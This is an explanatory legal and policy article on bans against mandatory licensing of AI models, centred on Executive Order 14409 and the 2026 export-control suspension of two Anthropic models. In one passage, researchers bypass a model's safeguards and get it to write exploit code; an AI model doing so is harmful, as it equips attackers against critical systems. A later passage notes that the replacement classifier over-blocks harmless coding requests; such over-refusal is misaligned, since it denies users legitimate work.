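# Legal bans on mandatory AI licensing: whether governments can be barred from requiring permits or pre-clearance for commercial models

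## What licensing means and who can forbid it

Governments license some products before they reach the public. In the United States, a drug maker needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it sells a new medicine, and a utility needs a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission before it runs a reactor. Since 2023, legislators, researchers and some AI companies have proposed similar rules for AI models, the trained systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Opponents fear that requiring permits would slow the technology and protect the firms that can best afford the paperwork. Some of them want laws that prohibit licensing, rather than having to fight each proposal as it comes.

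In general, a law can stop the government from requiring a company to get permission before releasing a commercial AI model, though less firmly than the word "ban" suggests. The bar may be in a constitution, a statute or a president's order. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has a clause on the subject. Whatever its form, the bar binds only the bodies its author can command, and only until the author or a higher authority removes it. It also applies only to what its wording covers, and licensing is hard to define.

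### Four elements of a license

Under a licensing requirement, a company must get permission before it acts, an official may refuse, and the law punishes a company that goes ahead anyway. "Permit" means the same thing as "license." Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, consider approval at three stages of a model's life: training the model, releasing its weights (the numbers that training produces, which together make up the model), and opening access through an API (an interface through which customers send requests to a model on the developer's servers). Pre-clearance means that officials must review a particular model and approve it before release.

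A rule that lacks any element of licensing is milder. A disclosure rule requires the company to publish information, such as test results, but not to get permission. A notification rule requires it to tell the government before it acts, again without needing approval. An outside audit brings in an independent examiner, whose findings may damage the company but who cannot forbid the release. If the law makes passing the audit a condition of release, however, the auditor becomes the licensing official. A stop order involves a refusal, because it suspends or restricts a model, but it applies to a company that did not need permission to start. Liability leaves the decision to the company and makes it pay if harm follows.

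*The Permit Power Revisited* (Biber and Ruhl, 2016) gives a longer definition for American administrative law. It defines a permit as an affirmative grant of permission, at an agency's discretion, to do what a statute otherwise prohibits. A statute must also empower the agency to grant the permit, and courts must be able to review the decision. The last two conditions suit a study of lawful permits, but they would leave a gap in a ban on licensing. An official who told developers to wait for approval without statutory authority would fall outside the definition, though opponents of licensing want to restrain that official as much as any other.

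Statutes can define licensing much more broadly. The *Administrative Procedure Act*, the general law on how US agencies make decisions, defines "license" to include certificates, registrations, charters and any "other form of permission". Registration is the hardest of these to classify. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, treats it as a separate tool from licensing, because a registrant files information so that the government can keep track of an activity, whereas a licensing agency reviews an application before granting anything. The paper concedes that the distinction is often unclear. Pesticide makers in the United States must "register" their products, but the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decides on each application after weighing costs against benefits, so this registration is effectively licensing. The paper also argues that a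 disclosure rule can operate as a licensing scheme if compliance costs so much that few developers can afford it. This stretches the meaning of licensing, because such a rule keeps firms out of the market without any official refusing them permission. A ban on licensing would probably leave the rule in place.

The effect of a ban therefore depends heavily on how it defines a license. If a legislature forbids only "licenses", an agency can call its approvals registrations. If it borrows the definition in the Administrative Procedure Act, it may forbid simple registries as well as permits. The European Union's 2006 Services Directive, which limits approval requirements for many service businesses, defines them by effect rather than name. Its term "authorisation scheme" covers any procedure under which a business is "in effect required to take steps" to obtain an official decision, express or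 implied, before it may offer or carry on a service.

### One release under five rules

Take a company that plans to release a model on 1 March 2027.

Suppose a company plans to release a model on 1 March. If the law requires only disclosure, the company must have its safety report ready by that day, and no official has to act. The government doesn't delay the release, but the public learns of any alarming findings only when the model comes out.

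Suppose instead that the law requires notification and a 30-day wait. To release on 1 March, the company must file by 30 January. Officials may read the filing, ask questions and warn banks or hospitals to prepare, but they cannot block the release, which is lawful even if nobody has read the filing. The wait burdens the company, but its length is known, so the company can plan around it. If it files on 15 February, it can release on 17 March.

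Under a license where official silence means no, the company cannot release its model until the agency approves it. If the company applies on 30 January and the agency has not decided by 1 March, or even by 1 June, the company must still hold the model back. The delay hurts both the company and the customers who would have used the model, and a short-staffed agency can block a release without ever refusing it. American chemicals law has worked this way since 2016. The EPA must now make an affirmative determination on the safety of each new chemical before it can go to market (EPA, 2016).

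If silence counts as approval, the pressure to act falls on the agency. The company again applies on 30 January, and the law gives the agency 30 days. Unless the agency refuses in that time, the company may release on 1 March. The company still has to wait the 30 days, but an agency that takes longer loses its chance to object, and the public bears the risk of a model that no official has examined. *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* (2011), in the US Code of Federal Regulations, similarly lets a drug trial begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application unless the FDA orders a hold. Chemicals law once had the same default. Before the 2016 reform, according to the National Law Review, EPA could let its 90-day review period run out, and the maker could then proceed. The reform kept a 90-day review but no longer treated silence as permission, and that alone changed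 what EPA called the fundamental nature of its review.

Finally, suppose the government can only issue stop orders. The company releases its model on 1 March without asking anyone. On 10 March officials find that the model helps intruders break into hospital networks. The agency must now gather evidence, issue the order and perhaps defend it in court. The model may harm people before the order takes effect. Once it does, the company loses sales and its customers lose a product they may have built their own work on. In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service notes a real use of this power, when the Trump administration required the developer Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking ability.

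The 30-day notification and the license with silence as consent look almost identical to a company, which files, waits and then releases its model under either one. They differ in whether officials can say no during the wait. If officials can issue a stop order in those 30 days, the notification becomes a license that is granted by default. Biber and Ruhl count such arrangements, in which a business gives notice and may proceed unless the agency moves to halt it, as permits. They call this type "permitted until prohibited", as against "prohibited until permitted". The Services Directive goes further, since its recitals treat even a duty to await acknowledgement of a filing as an authorisation scheme.

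Notification can also be a first step toward licensing. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) recommends exploring a path on which companies at first only notify the government of large training runs, later submit risk assessments, and eventually need a regulator's approval to train models and to release them. An opponent of licensing could see this path as a reason to forbid even the notification requirement, but that would leave the government uninformed about large training runs.

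### Frontier models and weights that nobody can recall

Much of the argument concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Belfield defines them as models that use more training compute (the amount of calculation that goes into training) than any before them and may pose risks to national security. Each law sets its own threshold, but by 2024 a common one was 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. Compute serves as a proxy for danger because a regulator can count it before training, while developers often learn what a model can do only afterward. Guha and colleagues consider it an imperfect proxy because better methods let smaller models match what once took a large one, and a developer can strengthen a finished model with further training or added software tools. A regulator can instead test capability directly, as Executive Order 14409 proposes for hacking,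 but only once the model is finished or nearly finished.

How the company releases the model matters as much as how capable it is. If customers reach it through an API, the model stays on the developer's servers, and the developer can switch it off the day a stop order arrives. If the company publishes the weights, anyone can download and copy them, run the model on their own or rented machines, and train it further to remove its safeguards. Even if the developer obeys a court order to take the file down within the hour, neither the developer nor the court can reach the copies. In the example above, a stop order on 10 March would end API access but do almost nothing about nine days of downloads.

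This is a strong reason for review before release, mainly when the model's weights can be downloaded. The Services Directive makes similar reasoning a legal test. A member state may keep an authorisation scheme only if it does not discriminate, serves an overriding public interest, and pursues an aim that no less restrictive measure can achieve, in particular because inspection afterward would come too late to be effective. Inspection afterward would seem to come too late for downloadable weights with dangerous capabilities. The argument is weaker for API access but still has some force, because a few days of access may be enough for serious harm, and thieves may steal weights that the developer never meant to publish. Guha and colleagues report that some proponents of licensing, fearing theft and leaks, have asked for licenses at the training stage too.

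### Who can bind whom

A president can bind federal agencies by executive order, but not Congress, the states or the next president. President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a set of federal AI rules, in October 2023, and President Donald Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, the first day of his new term.

Congress can bind the president and the agencies by statute, and it can bind the states through preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. Even without a ban, agencies have only the powers that Congress gives them, and Mark and Scher conclude that Congress would have to pass new legislation before any agency could run an approval scheme for AI. A statutory ban could still block attempts to find that authority in older laws that Congress wrote for other purposes.

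A state legislature can bind its own agencies and, on most subjects, its cities and counties. For example, the *Right to compute* section of the Montana Code Annotated (2025) limits government restrictions on the private ownership or use of computing resources to those "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling interest. The section does not mention licensing and would allow a permit rule that met this test.

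A constitution binds all of these bodies, and courts enforce it. In the United States, the relevant text is the First Amendment. Under it, judges closely scrutinize any prior restraint, meaning a government bar on speech before it takes place.

A treaty binds the governments that join it, and European Union law binds the member states. The Services Directive, for example, restricts what national governments may require, but more specific EU legislation takes precedence over it. EU lawmakers can therefore still require approval where they forbid a member state to do so.

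Statutory bans have a further weakness that drafting cannot fix. An ordinary legislature cannot stop its successor from repealing a law or dictate the words the successor must use to do so. An American example is an 1871 statute, which provides that when Congress repeals a criminal penalty, people who have already incurred it remain liable unless the new law "expressly" says otherwise. In 2010 Congress cut the penalties for crack cocaine without expressly addressing earlier offenders. In *Dorsey v. United States* (2012), the U.S. Supreme Court nonetheless applied the lower penalties to people who had offended before the change but were sentenced after it. The justices split five to four over what Congress had intended, but the dissenters agreed with the majority that "express-statement requirements of this sort are ineffective". Justice Antonin Scalia, who wrote the dissent, had earlier mocked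 the idea that one Congress could demand a "magical password" from the next, a phrase quoted in the Yale Journal on Regulation.

A ban on AI licensing might well include a clause saying that no later act creates a license requirement unless it names the ban and repeals it. Courts could use the clause as a guide when a later act was unclear, but if that act plainly set up a licensing agency, the agency would have its power despite the clause. The ban would still help its supporters by forcing opponents to change the law. Agencies must obey the old statute until both houses of Congress pass a new one and the president signs it, or until two-thirds of each house overrides a veto. Binding later Congresses as well would require a constitutional amendment, which three-quarters of the states must approve.

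## What the June 2026 executive order says about licensing

The licensing clause in Executive Order 14409 states that one section of the order gives no authority for licensing, which is much weaker than forbidding it. Many people still described the clause as a ban when President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. One was David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had stepped down in March as the White House's chief AI adviser but kept much of his influence.

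### From the May draft to the signed order

The order was a response to Mythos, an Anthropic model with exceptional hacking ability. Anthropic had restricted who could use it, fearing that hackers would use it to attack critical infrastructure. Trump's advisers disagreed about what the government should do. As Kahn (2026) recounts in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested reviewing models the way the FDA reviews drugs. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, rebuked him on social media. The Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies fought over who would test the models.

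The resulting draft was milder than Hassett's idea. It invited developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 90 days, and Anthropic and OpenAI both indicated support. Trump planned to sign it on 21 May but called off the ceremony hours beforehand. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that Sacks, Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had all spoken with him since the previous night. According to a Politico story that Kahn cites, Sacks feared de facto licensing, in which no law requires approval but developers wait for it anyway. He also worried that a later administration could easily make the vetting mandatory.

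Twelve days later, Trump signed nearly the same document. It cut the government's window from 90 days to 30, though some in the industry had wanted 14. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a comparison of the two texts by the lobbying firm BGR, found only one other notable change, the addition of the Secretary of Commerce to the officials the lead agencies must consult.

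It is less clear who deserves credit for the licensing clause. A source quoted in Axios's *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) said that Sacks and Ryan Baasch, Hassett's deputy, had pushed for it, and that Sacks had kept the framework voluntary when others wanted a mandate. But the leaked draft, which Gizmodo printed in full in *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, already had a voluntary framework and an identical licensing clause. If the source is right, Sacks won both points before the May ceremony collapsed, and the delay mainly gained him the shorter window.

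### What section 3 asks of developers

Section 3 gave a group of agencies 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to design a test and a framework for using it. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead the work.

Under the order, a "classified benchmarking process" measures how well a model can hack. A model that passes a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting other officials. The order's wording could mean that the director only sets the threshold or also rules on each model. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) takes it to mean that the NSA rules on each model, which seems more workable because the order names no other official to make those rulings.

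Agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company may not know where the threshold lies. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, objected that researchers would not know whether the order covered the model they were training. His colleague Samuel Hammond thought the secrecy was mostly unnecessary, because AI companies routinely publish results on dangerous capabilities without revealing the test questions. Mowshowitz (2026) collects both comments in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier*.

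Under the framework, a developer may ask the government whether a model is covered and may give the government access to it for up to 30 days. The developer may also work with officials to select "trusted partners", who get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The order does not define "trusted partner" or set criteria for choosing one.

The 30 days run before the release to these partners, not the public release, as Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* points out. A company that wants its partners to have a model on 1 March, and offers the government the full 30 days, gives the government access on 30 January. The public gets the model later, and the order does not set how long the partner stage lasts. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*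 therefore warns that the public release can be delayed by more than 30 days. Neil Chilson, a technology policy analyst whom Mowshowitz also quotes, points out that the government has no firm deadline for deciding whether a model is covered or for giving its views on partners.

On paper, none of this amounts to a license. The company picks its own release date, officials have no stated power to refuse, and the order sets no penalty for a company that doesn't take part. It also doesn't tell officials what to do if they conclude that a model is dangerous. Mitchell (2026) reported the same gap in *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns*, before the planned May signing. Officials come closest to a power of refusal in the choice of partners. The order calls for collaboration but doesn't specify who decides if the company wants to include a bank and the government objects.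 If officials treat their consent as required, they can keep the model from that bank.

### Section 3(c), phrase by phrase

The clause opens with "Nothing in this section", so it applies only to section 3 of the order. It does not affect powers that agencies have under other orders or acts of Congress.

The next words, "shall be construed", make the clause a rule of construction, which is an instruction on how to read a text. It guides whoever interprets section 3, such as an agency lawyer or a judge, but does not forbid officials to demand a license.

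Section 3 must not be read "to authorize the creation of" a license requirement, a phrase that most accounts get wrong. It means that section 3 doesn't give agencies the power to require licenses, but it doesn't forbid them from doing so either. An agency that already has the power to require approval can still use that power.

Section 3(c) disclaims a licensing power that the president could not have created by order alone. As Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders*, an introduction by the Congressional Research Service, an order has legal effect only if it rests on the president's constitutional powers or on authority delegated by Congress. When Trump ordered agencies in 2017 to withhold grants from "sanctuary" cities, a federal appeals court held the order unconstitutional because Congress had not authorized that condition on the grants. Executive Order 14409 names no particular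 statute as the source of the president's authority. Whether an existing statute would support licensing is a separate question.

The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The word "mandatory" leaves out arrangements that companies join because refusing would be costly, and the federal government is a large customer for many of these companies. The order does not define any of the three kinds of requirement, but a duty to notify the government and a stop order probably fall outside all of them.

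The clause covers a broader range of stages in a model's life, listing "development, publication, release, or distribution". But it refers to "new AI models" without defining "new", so it might not cover an order suspending a model that customers already use.

Two of the order's closing provisions weaken the clause further. Section 5(a) says that nothing in the order impairs "the authority granted by law" to a department or agency. Even if a court somehow read section 3(c) as a prohibition, an agency could answer that section 5(a) preserves its statutory powers. Section 5(c) says that the order creates no right enforceable against the government, so a developer whom officials told to wait could not win in court by citing section 3(c). The developer could still argue that the agency had no statutory power to make the demand, because courts can set aside agency action that conflicts with a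 statute, but that argument does not depend on the order.

### A clause that would forbid licensing

The same president had already shown how to write a prohibition. Executive Order 14178, which appeared in the Federal Register as *Strengthening American Leadership in Digital Financial Technology* (2025), deals with digital currency issued by a central bank. It provides that "agencies are hereby prohibited from undertaking any action" to establish, issue or promote one, except to the extent required by law. A similar clause for AI might read:

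> Except where a statute requires it, no agency may require any person to obtain government approval, under whatever name, before developing, publishing, releasing or distributing an AI model. No agency may seek the same result by threatening to use another legal power against a person who proceeds without approval. This section applies notwithstanding section 5(a).

The clause above would mainly change how agencies may use powers they already have. Suppose an older statute allows the Commerce Department to require approval for certain software but does not oblige it to. Under the order that Trump signed, the department can apply that statute to an AI model, but the clause would prevent this because its exception covers only what a statute requires. The words "under whatever name" would cover an approval that an agency called a registration, and the clause's second sentence would cover an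 official who hinted at adverse consequences without issuing a formal demand.

Without the last sentence, a general promise to preserve agency powers could override the prohibition. The digital currency order contains both a prohibition and the usual promise, so an agency could at least argue about which prevails. The drawback of the stricter wording for AI is that officials who found a dangerous model would have to wait for the president to change the order before they could use a discretionary power to hold it back.

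The weakness of a bar imposed by executive order is that any president can quickly revoke or amend it by signing another order, normally without consulting Congress. An executive order directs the executive branch, can have the force of law, and stays in effect after the president who signed it leaves office. Richards gives the example of a 1992 order by George H. W. Bush that required federal contractors to post notices about employees' right not to join a union. Bill Clinton revoked the requirement in 1993, George W. Bush restored it in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked it again in 2009. A prohibition on AI licensing could be revoked and restored in the same way. And as long as section 5(c) remained, a developer could not enforce the prohibition and would have to persuade the White House to discipline its own agency.

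### Three readings of the clause

On the day of the signing, Sacks wrote on X that the order "expressly forbids the creation of a new licensing, preclearance, or permitting regime" (quoted in NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight*, 2026). The Washington Times (2026) reported that the order "explicitly prohibits" such a requirement, and Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* used "explicitly forbids". The order only declines to authorize such a regime, but all three accounts describe this as a prohibition. Sacks also applied the word "new" to the licensing regime, whereas in the order it describes the AI models.

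The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is more precise because it keeps the phrase "construed to authorize". But it omits "in this section", so the disclaimer seems to cover the whole order.

Courts start with the text of an order, though they sometimes also consider the administration's public statements about it. In the sanctuary cities case, the government offered a memorandum in which the attorney general interpreted the order more narrowly. The court declined to follow the memorandum, partly because that interpretation did not fit the text. An adviser's post on X would probably carry less weight.

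Sacks's own objections in May also count against his reading. The draft that he reportedly feared would become de facto licensing already contained the clause he later praised for forbidding it. The change was to the window, which was cut to 30 days. Sacks called this a "game changer" because companies could now take part without delaying their releases. In the same post he conceded that "bureaucratic mission creep is always a danger", and wrote that, most importantly, he did not believe Trump would allow a licensing regime, an assurance that covers only Trump's presidency.

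Mowshowitz, a critic of the order, wrote that the clause "does exactly nothing" and that the framework was already a licensing requirement in practice, because no developer would risk telling the president no. He is nearly right about the clause, since it would defeat only an agency that cited section 3 as its authority for a permit rule, and few agency lawyers would try that. His view of the framework is a prediction about how officials and companies will behave, so reading the order cannot settle it.

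Ball made a narrower criticism, that the order was "teeing up the infrastructure for a model licensing regime". Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight, but Stopped at the Trailhead* (2026) welcomes that infrastructure. It argues that the hacking benchmark could support a mandatory review, because it is relatively easy to test whether a model can exploit a software flaw, and that a voluntary review cannot bind a reckless developer. The article wrongly treats section 3(c) as an addition to the May draft, but its main point stands. A government that later wanted licensing would already have a test, a threshold and experienced staff. It would still need the legal authority to make companies take part, which section 3 does not provide.

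Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, calls the administration's conduct a "stark contradiction" of section 3(c). The conduct does contradict what Sacks told the public about the order. A conflict with the text is harder to find, because the department relied on powers from outside section 3, and section 5(a) left those powers unchanged.

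## How models were held back in 2026 without a license law

Congress wrote export control law to keep sensitive goods and know-how away from foreign adversaries. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a license before a company sends a controlled item abroad. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations. In June 2026 the department used these powers against two Anthropic models, and the company took both off the market. Two weeks later OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, limited the launch of its new model at the government's request.

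### The letter to Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defending their own software.

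Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an intruder could exploit one of them. After the government learned of their report, the administration tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to an official's account in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) summarizes a similar account from David Sacks, in which officials asked the company to fix the weakness or withdraw the model and it refused.

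At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company had ninety minutes to comply, according to the nonprofit Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a later lawsuit over government records. This was an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs an export license for a given item. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can send one without publishing a rule or taking public comment, and the requirement applies at once. BIS had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China. The government had also long required export licenses for some encryption software, but the law firm Greenberg Traurig's note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

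The letter required a license before Anthropic could let any foreign national use either model, including those who were in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Transformer argues that officials knew this would happen and wanted Fable 5 off the American market too. Their motive is hard to prove, but one official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems. That reasoning would apply to American users as much as to foreign ones.

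Checking nationality would not have protected every American customer either. Legion LegalTech, a small California company, makes drafting software for litigators. Its chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, swore in a court filing that all of its developers except him are based in Canada (Rothrock (2026), in *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock*). He learned of the letter when Fable 5 stopped working mid-project. If Legion had already launched a product that relied on the model, that product would have gone offline too.

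Anthropic complied but disputed the reasons. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It called the flaws minor and already known, and noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the department had not restricted, could find them too. It also argued that no developer can make a model's safeguards impossible to bypass, so applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. Sacks disagreed about the danger, saying that the bypass made a cyber weapon usable. Anthropic later tested eight other models, some older and much weaker than Fable 5, and all eight reproduced the exploit from Amazon's report. If those tests are right, the bypass gave attackers little that they couldn't get elsewhere.

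The two sides settled within three weeks. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organizations. Four days later Lutnick wrote that a license was "no longer required" for either model, in a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Public access returned on 1 July. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to work alongside official testers, and computing power for their research. It does not describe these promises as conditions for lifting the controls, though it announced them on the same day.

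### Whether answering a prompt is an export

The department had authority only over exports. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the journal's blog, examines the text of the department's letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June. The department cited two provisions. The first, section 744.22 of the regulations, covers military-intelligence uses by users from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. This provision is a strange basis for a rule that also covers Canadians, and the department did not say in the letter what military-intelligence use the models served. The second, section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. That fits an AI model better, but the department would still have to show that a customer's use of the model is an export.

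The regulations cover both items sent out of the country and "deemed exports", which happen inside the United States. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, the law treats this as an export to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. For example, if an American firm shows controlled blueprints to a French engineer in Chicago, that counts as an export to France.

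It is less clear what Anthropic releases when Fable 5 answers a question. A foreign employee who works directly with the model's weights probably receives controlled technology, and Rozenshtein considers the weights the clearest fit for export law. But customers never get the weights. They send a prompt to Anthropic's servers and receive text. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and neither is potential access to technology, because it does not reveal the technology.

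Cloud computing is the closest precedent against the department. A customer who runs a program on someone else's servers uses the program without receiving it, and BIS has treated this as a service outside the regulations. Fable 5 is used the same way. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. Rozenshtein takes the bill as a sign that the House thought existing law did not cover such use. The bill is weak evidence on its own, since legislators sometimes pass a bill just to settle a doubt, but it is consistent with how BIS had treated cloud services for years.

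The essay draws a second analogy from ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run. Giving a foreign person source code can be a deemed export, but the regulations exclude object code, even though a patient engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. The essay argues that letting someone use a model likewise shouldn't count as a release just because they could copy the model by studying its answers. The exclusion covers only deemed exports, so the analogy helps Anthropic most with foreign users inside the United States. But users abroad don't receive source or object code unless they ask the model to write some.

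The department's best reply is probably that a model's answers can together give away its technology, even if no single answer does. In a practice called distillation, a rival sends a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories, including China's DeepSeek, of doing this. But this argument concerns bulk copying. It would support limits on how much a suspicious customer can ask, but it hardly explains why a Canadian lawyer may not ask anything. Moreover, the dispute in June was about bypassed safeguards, not copying.

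Rozenshtein offers a theory that avoids the question of access. The regulations define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and some hacking tools are controlled. An answer that teaches a foreign user to build such a tool might therefore be technology, and Anthropic clearly releases the answer by sending it. But this theory covers only dangerous answers. To justify cutting off every foreign user, the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop those answers, and the two sides disputed this. The Harvard essay objects that the letter restricted the models, not their outputs, and never identified a controlled item that the outputs would help to build. It adds that answers a model has not yet written are at most potential access.

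Other statutes would not have helped much. The president's sanctions powers can cover services, and the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, but the statute that authorizes them protects "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, called the legal framework at least plausible on its face. The Harvard essay, which drew on the letter's text, found the department's position novel and uncertain. The department's case is good for employees who handle the weights but looks weak for ordinary customers, because there it needs a meaning of "release" that BIS itself had not used.

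No court ruled on whether the letter was lawful. On 23 June Legion sued in federal court in Washington, claiming that the department had exceeded the Export Control Reform Act and other statutes, and asked for a preliminary injunction. The government withdrew the letter a week later, and Legion dropped its case, *Legion LegalTech v. United States*, once its access returned. BIS can therefore send a similar letter to another developer without having to distinguish an adverse ruling. It could also easily impose and lift another restriction before a judge reaches the merits, since this one lasted only 18 days.

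### The request to OpenAI

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to the public on 26 June, but instead gave it to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes the company as saying that officials had asked for this, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, as calling it bad news. OpenAI added that such a process should not become the "long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given the company the "green light" for a broad launch.

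In this case the government made a request that OpenAI could apparently have declined. Ten days before the preview, the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) had noted that developers seemed free under the June executive order to release a model over the government's objections, but knew they might face legal and financial retaliation. They had reason to worry, because in February the Defense Department had labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop contract limits on domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge found the designation an unconstitutional abuse of executive power.

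The Center for American Progress infers that the June letter worked as an implicit threat to other developers. OpenAI described its decision to give up a public launch as part of its continuing engagement with the government, so the inference goes beyond what the company has said. But it is reasonable, because OpenAI wanted that launch and gave it up two weeks after a competitor had lost its best models on ninety minutes' notice.

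### The secret framework and the September accord

On 3 August the White House announced that it had completed the executive order's voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. It would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would use the framework (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The framework is not classified, but an official told reporters that the government does not have to "broadcast" everything that is unclassified. Participating companies saw the details, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia, according to AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*.

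Four days later, Protect Democracy requested the text, the list of participants and the legal basis under the Freedom of Information Act, and it sued on 1 September. It did not ask for the classified hacking tests or thresholds. The government soon handed over 132 pages, which revealed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). Semafor reported that more than two dozen organizations from the left and the right also asked the White House to publish the framework. In early November, the Office of the National Cyber Director declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement in the lawsuit (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

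The secrecy makes it harder for companies outside the arrangement to plan. Rothrock does not oppose careful review of powerful models, but he can't tell whether the government might suspend one overnight, so he doesn't know whether to use scarce engineering time on backups. He also doesn't know whether his competitors are among the roughly one hundred organizations that reportedly get covered models early. Publishing the tests might help hackers or let developers train their models to pass, but that doesn't justify hiding how an organization applies for early access or what happens when officials and a developer disagree.

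Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) describes the framework as a review of models whose code the developer does not release. If that description is right and the framework also excludes models with downloadable weights, it misses the releases where advance review matters most.

On 29 September, President Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI. The signers were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's xAI. They promised internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord initially set no deadlines. At a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, the companies agreed to form internal safety-monitoring teams and hire outside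 auditors by 31 December. Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty, according to Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*.

### Which of these arrangements were licenses

The table below checks each arrangement of 2026 for the four elements of a license.

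| Arrangement | Permission needed? | Before release? | Can officials refuse? | Legal penalty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export letter to Anthropic | Yes, to serve foreign nationals | No, three days after | Yes | Yes |
| Limited preview of GPT-5.6 | In practice | Yes, before the public launch | In practice | None known |
| Voluntary framework | Not under the executive order | Yes, if a company takes part | The order states no such power | None in the order |
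| September accord | No | No | No | No |

The letter to Anthropic imposed a real license requirement, backed by the Export Control Reform Act, which punishes willful violations with fines and prison. Only the timing was unusual, because Anthropic had lawfully released both models before it needed anyone's permission. From 12 June on, the company had to get a license before it could serve another foreign customer. For Americans, the letter worked more like a stop order, because although it did not prohibit Anthropic from serving them, the company had no way to do so without also serving foreigners.

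The partial restoration on 26 June came closest to pre-clearance. The government decided which organizations could use Mythos 5 while others waited, and it has not published their names or its criteria. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes a later post in which Lutnick described the whole process in licensing terms, writing that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

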